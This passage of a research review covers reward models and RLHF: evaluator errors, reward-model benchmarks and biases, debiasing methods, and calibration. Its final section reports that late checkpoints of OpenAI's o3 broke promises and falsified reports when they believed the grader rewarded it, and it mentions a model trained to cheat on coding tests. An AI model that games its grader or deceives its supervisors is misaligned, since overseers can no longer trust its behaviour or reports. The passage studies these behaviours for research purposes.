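More time should help when evaluators make mistakes because they haven't read the source. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. To establish the correct answers, Wen and colleagues relied on groups of three to five people with no time limit, whose judgements they describe as too expensive for training at scale. They did not vary the evaluators' time limit, so their results don't show how much a longer one would have helped.

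Expertise does not fully solve the problem either, as the experienced programmers in the same study showed. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice mistakes made by an AI judge of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors planted among its outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. If an AI judge made 100 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, experts with these rates would catch 44 mistakes and reject 90 correct outputs, so only about a third of their rejections would be justified. The experts also did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

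AI systems can also help human evaluators by criticising an answer or arguing against it. The largest gain comes from debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who could not read the full passage reached 88% accuracy with the debate, compared with 60% without it. The debaters could quote the passage, and the judges could check whether a quotation was genuine. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no such check when the model invented evidence. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate and automatically generated tests as promising forms of help, but note that few studies have tried them on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

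These methods also need an assistant that can find flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of proposed machine learning experiments that were identical except that one had a serious design flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They tended to favour detailed and conventional designs, even when the conventional detail was the flaw. People who rely on such an assistant may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

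AI judges are also vulnerable to pressure. Wu had 15 language models choose between two responses. When Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other response, nine of the models corrected the mistake almost every time. When Wu described their choice correctly but pushed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Replacing people with AI judges would not by itself remove sycophancy from the feedback.

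### What short laboratory tasks can show

Experiments like these can establish cause and effect. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the trained or the untrained model. The researchers randomly assigned who received flattering advice, so differences between the groups don't depend on who chose to take part. When the task has a known answer, the researchers can also count mistakes, which a developer with ordinary preference data cannot do.

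The rate of these mistakes in commercial training is much harder to estimate. To compare the two models on equal terms, Wen and colleagues drew most of their sample equally from questions both models got right and questions both got wrong, then reweighted the results. Their evaluators judged one output as right or wrong, whereas RLHF labellers usually compare several, and seeing a good answer next to a bad one may make an error easier to spot. The three-minute limit is strict for a contractor working from detailed instructions, but generous compared with Chatbot Arena, where Wen and colleagues suppose that a vote may take about a minute.

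Short studies measure what people say right after a conversation. Cheng and colleagues recorded how willing participants were to repair a relationship, but did not check whether they later did so. A single session also cannot show whether people who act on a flattering adviser's bad advice learn to distrust the adviser or come to depend on it more. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and compare how they rated the advice at the time with how they judged it once they knew the consequences.

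## Direct examination of reward models

Judges' mistakes can end up in the reward model, and a developer can look for them there before training a policy. A reward model can score any text, so it is easy to test. The developer writes responses of known quality and checks which ones score higher.

### Accuracy on comparisons with known answers

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public benchmark, with a better and a worse response to each prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real chatbot conversations and had not been used in earlier benchmarks. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing would pass 25%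 of the time on these prompts.

The table shows how the researchers established the right answers, and the scores of the model that came top, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | What separates right from wrong | How the researchers checked | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual errors, some planted deliberately | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then by hand | 66.3 |
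| Maths | The answer | Majority vote, then by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | Whether to comply or refuse | Rubrics, then by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | Whether the response addresses the prompt | Checked the method, not every item | 98.4 |
| Ties | Any correct answer should beat any wrong one | By hand | 81.2 |

The average is 84.1. The test is stricter than a pairwise one because each item has three wrong answers. A model that placed each wrong answer below the right one 92% of the time, independently, would pass only $0.92^3$, or 78%, of the items.

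The "ties" items are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score all the right answers above all the wrong ones, by a margin larger than the spread among the right ones. That spread matters in training. If "red" scores 0.5 higher than "green" and the reference policy produces both equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ produces "red" about 150 times as often.

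The top score for conventional reward models has changed little. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed the same Skywork model, at 84.1, as the best of the conventional reward models it compared. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher overall score for a system that combines rubrics, an overall rating and constraints checked by a program.

Public benchmarks also become less useful as developers train towards them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 comparisons from an earlier training set because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed more for models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models, which may mean some developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark.

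### Do the scores predict anything?

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score well on the RewardBench 2 benchmark also give good results in use. For best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The policy began at 54.1, and DPO on the same preference data brought it to 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had been built from a different version of the language model than the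 policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other researchers found similar gaps between benchmark scores and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used several reward models to label data for DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model was the most accurate on two benchmarks, but smaller models corrected for bias often produced better chatbots.

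The experiments with a known true reward also suggested that accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts the results of best-of-n sampling better than it predicts the results of training that takes the policy far from its starting point.

### Accurate but slow to teach

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to most of what the policy currently produces, both the learned and the true reward rise slowly during training. The speed depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses, which can be low even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

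Suppose a policy gives a good answer 2% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a bad one 49% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A scores them 1, 0.01 and 0, which is the right order. Reward model B scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which wrongly puts the middling answer first. If the policy stores one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response $y$, and its probabilities $\pi_y$ are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, then following the gradient changes the average true reward at the rate

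$$\sum_y \pi_y^2\,(r_y-\bar r)(\hat r_y-\bar{\hat r}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and the bars mark averages under the policy. This comes to 0.001 for A and 0.060 for B, so the less accurate model improves the policy nearly 60 times as fast at first. Rescaling the two sets of scores to equal variance would still leave B about 16 times as fast. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, A would take the policy to a true reward of 1, whereas B would leave it at 0.5.

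The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so Razin and colleagues conclude that different starting policies need different reward models. A ranking that ignores the policy can't identify the best reward model for every starting policy. Their theorem could help explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models did badly, but neither paper establishes that low variance was the cause.

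### Distances between reward functions

Another approach measures the overall distance between two reward functions. To be useful, this distance must not change under potential shaping or multiplication by a positive constant, since neither changes the best policy.

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first replaces each reward $R$ by a standard version:

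$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here the tester samples the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ from chosen distributions. Any shaping term added to $R$ cancels in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the standard versions of the two rewards, which removes differences of scale, and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

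For a chatbot that gives one answer, the same idea means subtracting each prompt's average score. Suppose three responses to each of two prompts have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 10, 12 and 14 for one prompt and −5, −3 and −1 for the other. The raw correlation is 0.21. After each prompt's average is subtracted, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. This is the right result, because the reward model would train the same policy as the true reward once its scale was adjusted.

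The EPIC distance depends on which responses the tester samples. The reward model in the earlier example scored ordinary responses worth 0 and 2 correctly but gave 10 to a rare, worthless class. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.95, so the distance is only 0.16, despite the harm that optimising this reward can do. If the three kinds of response counted equally, the correlation would be −0.33 and the distance 0.81. STARC, a later family of distances by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), also removes shaping and scale, but gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from optimising one reward in place of the other. A small STARC distance therefore limits the harm, whichever policy training produces.

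Both methods need a true reward to compare with, and researchers don't have one for a chatbot. They can still measure the distance between two learned rewards, but, as with ensembles, agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

### Changing one feature of an answer

One way to test a chatbot's reward model is to take an answer of known quality, change one thing that shouldn't matter, and see whether the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models this way: three from the Skywork-V2 series, including the leader on RewardBench 2, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

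The test for length bias used school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480. A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it was padded. The test for the effect of expressed doubt used questions from four collections on maths, reasoning and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A hedged correct answer may reasonably score below a plain correct one, but it should still score above a wrong one. The test for sycophancy took questions that the reward model already got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

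| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Scores the user's wrong suggestion highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
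| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. On these problems, it can't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it scores an answer higher when it is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers chose training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues find that they overcorrected, so a short wrong answer now often scores higher than a long right one. A language model padded the answers and may have made them less clear as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole drop.

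The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was hedged. On the maths questions, the leading Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

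Fein and colleagues also varied the position of the correct option in a list. In ordinary sentences, the leading Skywork model's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by 1.8 points on a broad test of academic knowledge. The newer models generally favoured the first option and DeBERTa the last.

**Style.** The researchers took 4,800 responses written by various language models and calculated how much more probable each response was under one model than under nine others, which indicates how much the response resembles that model's writing. The average correlation between this measure and reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual pairs of reward model and language model. The responses were not matched and also differed in quality, so the correlation may partly reflect that some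 models write better answers.

RM-Bench, another benchmark, gives more direct evidence about formatting. The better response is the more elaborately formatted one in its easy part and the plainer one in its hard part. In the results that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores 88.9% on the easy part and 42.1% on the hard part, which is worse than guessing. A newer one, trained on about 40 million comparisons, scores 97.6% and 93.5%. Better training data can evidently remove much of this bias, at least in the form the benchmark measures.

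### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues repaired their reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, a vector $h$. The final layer then turns $h$ into the reward. The repair works on this vector:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted feature, such as padded and short versions of the same correct answers.
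2. Average the vectors of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for the feature.
3. For every new response, measure how far its vector extends along $p$ and subtract that part: $h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$. With $\alpha=1$, nothing along $p$ remains.
4. Pass the new vector to the final layer as usual.

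Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers, the first representing length and the second correctness, and that the reward is the second minus half the first. A short correct answer at $(1,2)$ scores 1.5, a padded correct answer at $(4,2)$ scores 0, and a short wrong answer at $(1,1)$ scores 0.5, so the wrong answer scores higher than the padded correct one. Setting the first number to zero changes the scores to 2, 2 and 1, so both correct answers score higher than the wrong one.

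The real repair came close to this for some models. Accuracy with padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen-based one, but only from 67.7% to 69.8% for the Llama-based Skywork model. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy with short correct answers, which shows that its earlier high accuracy came from scoring longer answers higher. The average penalty for hedging almost disappeared in all five models, but position bias fell significantly in only some of them.

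The length repair hardly changed general accuracy, lowering the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the whole gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The repair also helped only slightly when the models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, raising average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

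Projection can also remove something useful. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how well the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Full projection ($\alpha=1$) raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Half-strength projection left the second model's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs labelled examples to decide how much to subtract.

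#### Why sycophancy resists

The same method failed on agreement with the user. On one set of questions, projection reduced the larger Qwen-based model's rate of endorsing wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong unaided, projection also reduced its rate of accepting correct suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the Allen Institute's model endorsed wrong suggestions more often after projection (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted correct ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

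Fein and colleagues explain that the direction for agreement overlaps with directions that carry useful information. A reward model can safely lose information about length, which has little bearing on whether a sum is right. A user's suggestion, however, is often correct. The reward model should raise the score for agreement when the suggestion is correct and lower it when the suggestion is wrong, but subtracting a single direction has the same effect in both cases. Even partial overlap leads to a loss of useful information. If the agreement direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that represents correctness, removing it also removes 36% of the variance along the correctness direction.

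#### Other repairs

A length penalty is simpler than projection, but it tends to replace one bias with another. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing length correction to the reward model FsfairX, its accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but its accuracy on the easy part fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Their own method finds individual units whose activity varies with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes each unit at its median value. This avoided the loss on the easy part, but accuracy on the hard part fell slightly, to 49.0%. For this model, the method avoided the trade-off largely because it changed little.

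*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) addresses several biases during training by penalising any correlation between the reward and features such as length and tone. The method still requires someone to list those features.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

When responses are very short, researchers can test every possible response instead of choosing which features to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently. The rankings also changed with the framing of the question, favoured common words, and showed bias against some identity groups. The search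 is complete only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and a model's scores for one-word answers are little evidence of how it scores an essay.

Some of these differences come from the language model a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and others report that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, such as success and freedom, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, such as love and friendship. The difference remained when both were trained on the same comparisons in the same way. Lambert and colleagues' argument implied the need for such a test, and the result contradicts the assumption that a reward model's preferences come only from its comparisons. Abilities also carry over from the language model. Malik and colleagues found that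 reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters were better at judging maths than Llama-based ones ten times larger.

Researchers can also search the comparisons used to train a reward model. Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), use a network to break responses down into features, describe each feature in words, and measure which ones predict people's choices. They found, for example, that users of Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, even when the alternative is toxic. Developers can correct such labels before training. Because this method only finds patterns that a reward model could learn, developers still have to test the model to see whether it learned them.

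*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates these two questions. A language model writes small programs that each check whether a text has a particular surface pattern, and a statistical test keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate samples. For ordinary text classifiers, the method then edits each pattern out of the text and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the statistical test to RewardBench 2 and found surface patterns associated with the correct responses. A reward model might gain some of its score from such patterns, though no one has yet shown that any does.

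#### Explanations tested by rewriting

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer names a behaviour that only the higher-scoring response shows, such as splitting a task into steps. A second language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* then uses DPO to train the explainer to favour explanations that pass over those that don't.

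For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. The rewriting may have caused some of the failures, because it can change more than the named behaviour.

He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and identified six likely biases:

- padding that adds length but little content
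- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- mentioning uses or topics beyond the question
- stronger, more decisive wording
- precise figures for uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated

The last of these would be hard to predict from Fein and colleagues' results. Their reward models penalised "I'm not entirely sure", whereas this one appears to reward claiming "80–90%" confidence, even if nothing supports the figure. The two studies used different reward models, but the contrast suggests that results for one form of hedging don't apply to every form.

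To reduce the six biases, He and colleagues inserted each one into responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only 2.5 points of the gain. For a stronger Skywork model, the scores were 76.9% before further training, 77.6% with ordinary data and 78.0% with targeted data.

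Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases and test them in repeated rounds. Automated searches like this make it easier to think of new biases, but they can find only biases involving features that a language model can describe and a rewriter can add or remove. A bias that depends on several features at once, or on whether the user is right, may not show up in any single edit.

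### Responses outside the test

The results of all these tests also depend on which responses they include. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 responses. Even if these were a random sample of what a policy produces, a kind of response that appears once in 10,000 would have a 47% chance of not appearing in the benchmark. If the reward model overrates that kind by 1 unit relative to all others, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ produces it about two-thirds of the time.

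Developers can cover more of these cases by testing the reward model on responses from the policy as it trains. People then have to judge these new responses, and they may miss the same kinds of errors they missed in the training data. The policy can also change after each test. Developers who want to know what the reward has produced therefore need to test the trained policy as well.

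## Tests of models trained on human preferences

Researchers can measure how training changes a policy by giving it the same test before and after. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports such tests for toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Several of these appear in official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, but the people who supplied the preference data were judging general helpfulness and harmlessness.

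### Five tests at each stage of training

Li and colleagues used four open models: three from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The preference data were about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses. The researchers then trained one copy with PPO, against a reward model that ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly, and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage, so each change can be traced to the stage that produced it.

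| Property | Test | Average change over the whole training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to provoke toxic text; the worst of five attempts counts | Negligible | None |
| Stereotypical bias | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | Imitation |
| Machine ethics | Say whether 983 actions, all of them wrong, are wrong | Missed wrongs down 31% | Both |
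| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer to 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details that the prompt marks as private | Leaks up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The percentages are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The bias score, the share of stereotypes the model agrees with, rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8.

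Toxicity rose slightly after imitation training and fell again after training on the comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute both changes to the data. A toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, so a model that imitates them learns some toxicity. It rated 8.6% of the rejected responses as highly toxic, so training on the comparisons tends to reduce toxicity.

A model that had become readier to answer "Yes" to any question would look both more biased and more ethical, which may explain both results. In both tests, the model chooses between "Yes" and "No". "Yes" counts as biased when the question is whether the model agrees with a stereotype, and as correct when the question is whether a wrong action is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason for the rise in bias. Their ethics test contains no harmless actions, so a model that calls everything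 wrong would still score well.

The privacy test also measures less than its name suggests. It tests which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. In the sample prompt, the model receives an instruction that phone numbers are private, then a list of people's numbers, then a request for one of them from the person who just supplied it. Training on comparisons seems to have made the models more likely to follow the latest request.

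### Tracing a change to the training data

Li and colleagues then tried to find the training examples behind each change. They used influence functions, which estimate what would happen to a test result if one training example counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the test example, $\nabla L$ is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases the loss on an example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If we ignore $H$, the score is negative when $\nabla L$ points in the same direction for both examples, which means the training example made the test outcome more likely.

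Inverting $H$ is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed the change in each layer's weights into a much smaller form. For each test example, they paired the model's answers from before and after a training stage. For PPO, they calculated the scores on the reward model because the policy is never trained directly on the comparisons. These scores therefore show which comparisons led the reward model to favour the new answers, but not how PPO then used the reward.

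Li and colleagues reversed the sign, so that a positive score means an example contributed to the change, and scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. For truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, the average score after imitation was only 0.021, which they attribute to a few examples contributing most of the change. They also picked out examples that looked harmful to a human reader, and the scores mostly matched that impression. This is a weak check, and a stronger one would be to remove the high-scoring examples, retrain and see whether the bias disappeared. They propose such pruning as an application but report no test of it.

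### Newer models

These models were small and are now old. Li and colleagues expected larger ones to show similar trends, because earlier research had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy in the areas that got worse.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied one of the five areas, bias, in Llama 3 8B. They took tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, put each into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is", and compared how probable the model found various personality traits as the next word. For a trait $t$, the association score is the average of

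$$\log\frac{p(t\mid\text{African American English})}{p(t\mid\text{Standard American English})}.$$

DPO and two other methods of preference training barely changed the pattern of these covert associations. DPO raised the average score by 0.175, but most traits moved by similar amounts, so the model still associated much the same traits with each dialect. If the model had first learned to imitate 100,000 example answers, DPO raised the score by only 0.053. Associations with explicitly named racial groups were easier to change. Asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype, as Li and colleagues did, can therefore miss associations that show up only when nobody mentions race.

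Developers now often train chatbots further to reason step by step. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' earlier good behaviour survives this training in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. Under neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for ordinary chatbots, 41.9% for models trained to imitate written-out reasoning, and 31.4% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on short ethics questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7% after imitation training, but refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7%, so much of the fall may be due to models declining to answer. Changes in the models' output distributions, measured by KL divergence, were often larger where behaviour had got worse.

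That study rewarded good reasoning, such as correct answers, not human approval. The study is evidence that a policy can later lose the effects of preference training, even if the original reward was sound. Neither study shows how a large current model trained on human preferences would do on Li and colleagues' five tests.

### Confidence and accuracy

Li and colleagues noticed that, as a side effect, training made their models' output more predictable at every stage, meaning that the models concentrated probability on fewer continuations. Such a model may be more certain than its accuracy justifies.

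A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a system is 94% confident in each of a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 24 points.

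The best-known early evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves, while models without this training are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests one reason. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being right, and the reference policy gives them those same probabilities. Suppose also that judges prefer the likelier answer 70% of the time. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by $(7/3)^{10}$, which raises them from 7:3 to about 11,000:1. The policy then gives that answer a probability of over 99.9%, although it is still right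 only 70% of the time. This happens even though the judges in this example have no bias towards confident answers. If the reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores, as several do, training pushes the policy further towards sounding certain.

Recent measurements are more mixed. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares open models before and after instruction tuning. On multiple-choice questions, calibration got significantly worse on many measures. The probability a model gave its chosen option was a good indicator of accuracy for most models, but in the tuned version of every Llama 2 and Mistral model, higher probability went with lower accuracy. On open-ended questions, some measures may have improved. Instruction tuning usually includes imitation as well as preference training, so these results do not isolate the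 effect of preferences.

Researchers disagree about why tuned models are overconfident. Some work from 2025 attributes this to "preference collapse", in which a model optimised for human preference ignores alternatives that might be correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which reviews that work, finds that tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers, and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. If the overconfidence depends partly on whether the model treats an answer as its own, improving the reward might not be the only way to reduce it.

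Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make a model calibrated, because a right answer earns the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%. Developers could add a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c=p$. However, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that models learn little from this penalty in long answers, because sampled answers differ more in what they claim than in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Its method instead targets calibration through preference training, by building pairs of answers in which one has corrected confidence levels and training the model to prefer that one.

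### Does the policy follow its grader?

All these tests measure what a policy does, but the last of the four steps at which intention can be lost concerns why the policy does it. In training, a policy that tries to get a high score from whatever rates its output can behave just like one that tries to do what its developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes a way to tell such policies apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, and measures it by changing that belief.

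Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers instead train it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that describe the grader's taste as a fact. The documents never show an AI system acting on this taste, so the model can't just copy the behaviour. The procedure for one coding habit is as follows:

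1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers habit $f$ and users prefer its opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of $f$ from the first's.

If the first copy uses $f$ in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users share them. The researchers also used OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in place of users.

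Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run, on three coding habits that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as using single or double quotation marks. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, leadership or the law, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other three. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and mixed on some of the more complex ones.

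The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding habits. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job and leaders who want honesty, while others described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the job finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
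|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. Developers who tested only the late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen a model that nearly always kept its word, with no sign of how much this depended on that belief.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same work, gives an example that needed no special training. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

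The researchers checked the method on models trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. Those trained to please the grader or the leadership showed the expected gaps on all four sets of tasks. The model trained to please users showed the expected gap on only one set, and slightly favoured the grader on the other three. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained with rewards it could earn by cheating on programming tests. The average gap for one habit was 33 points in the original model and 86 in Redwood's version.

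This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a policy's attention to the reward process. But it comes from a single run, and the grader in the documents was an automated judge of code. No one has used this method to show that a reward model trained on human preferences has the same effect, or that a released model, after safety training, behaves like these versions of o3. The training documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

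### Auditing for a hidden objective

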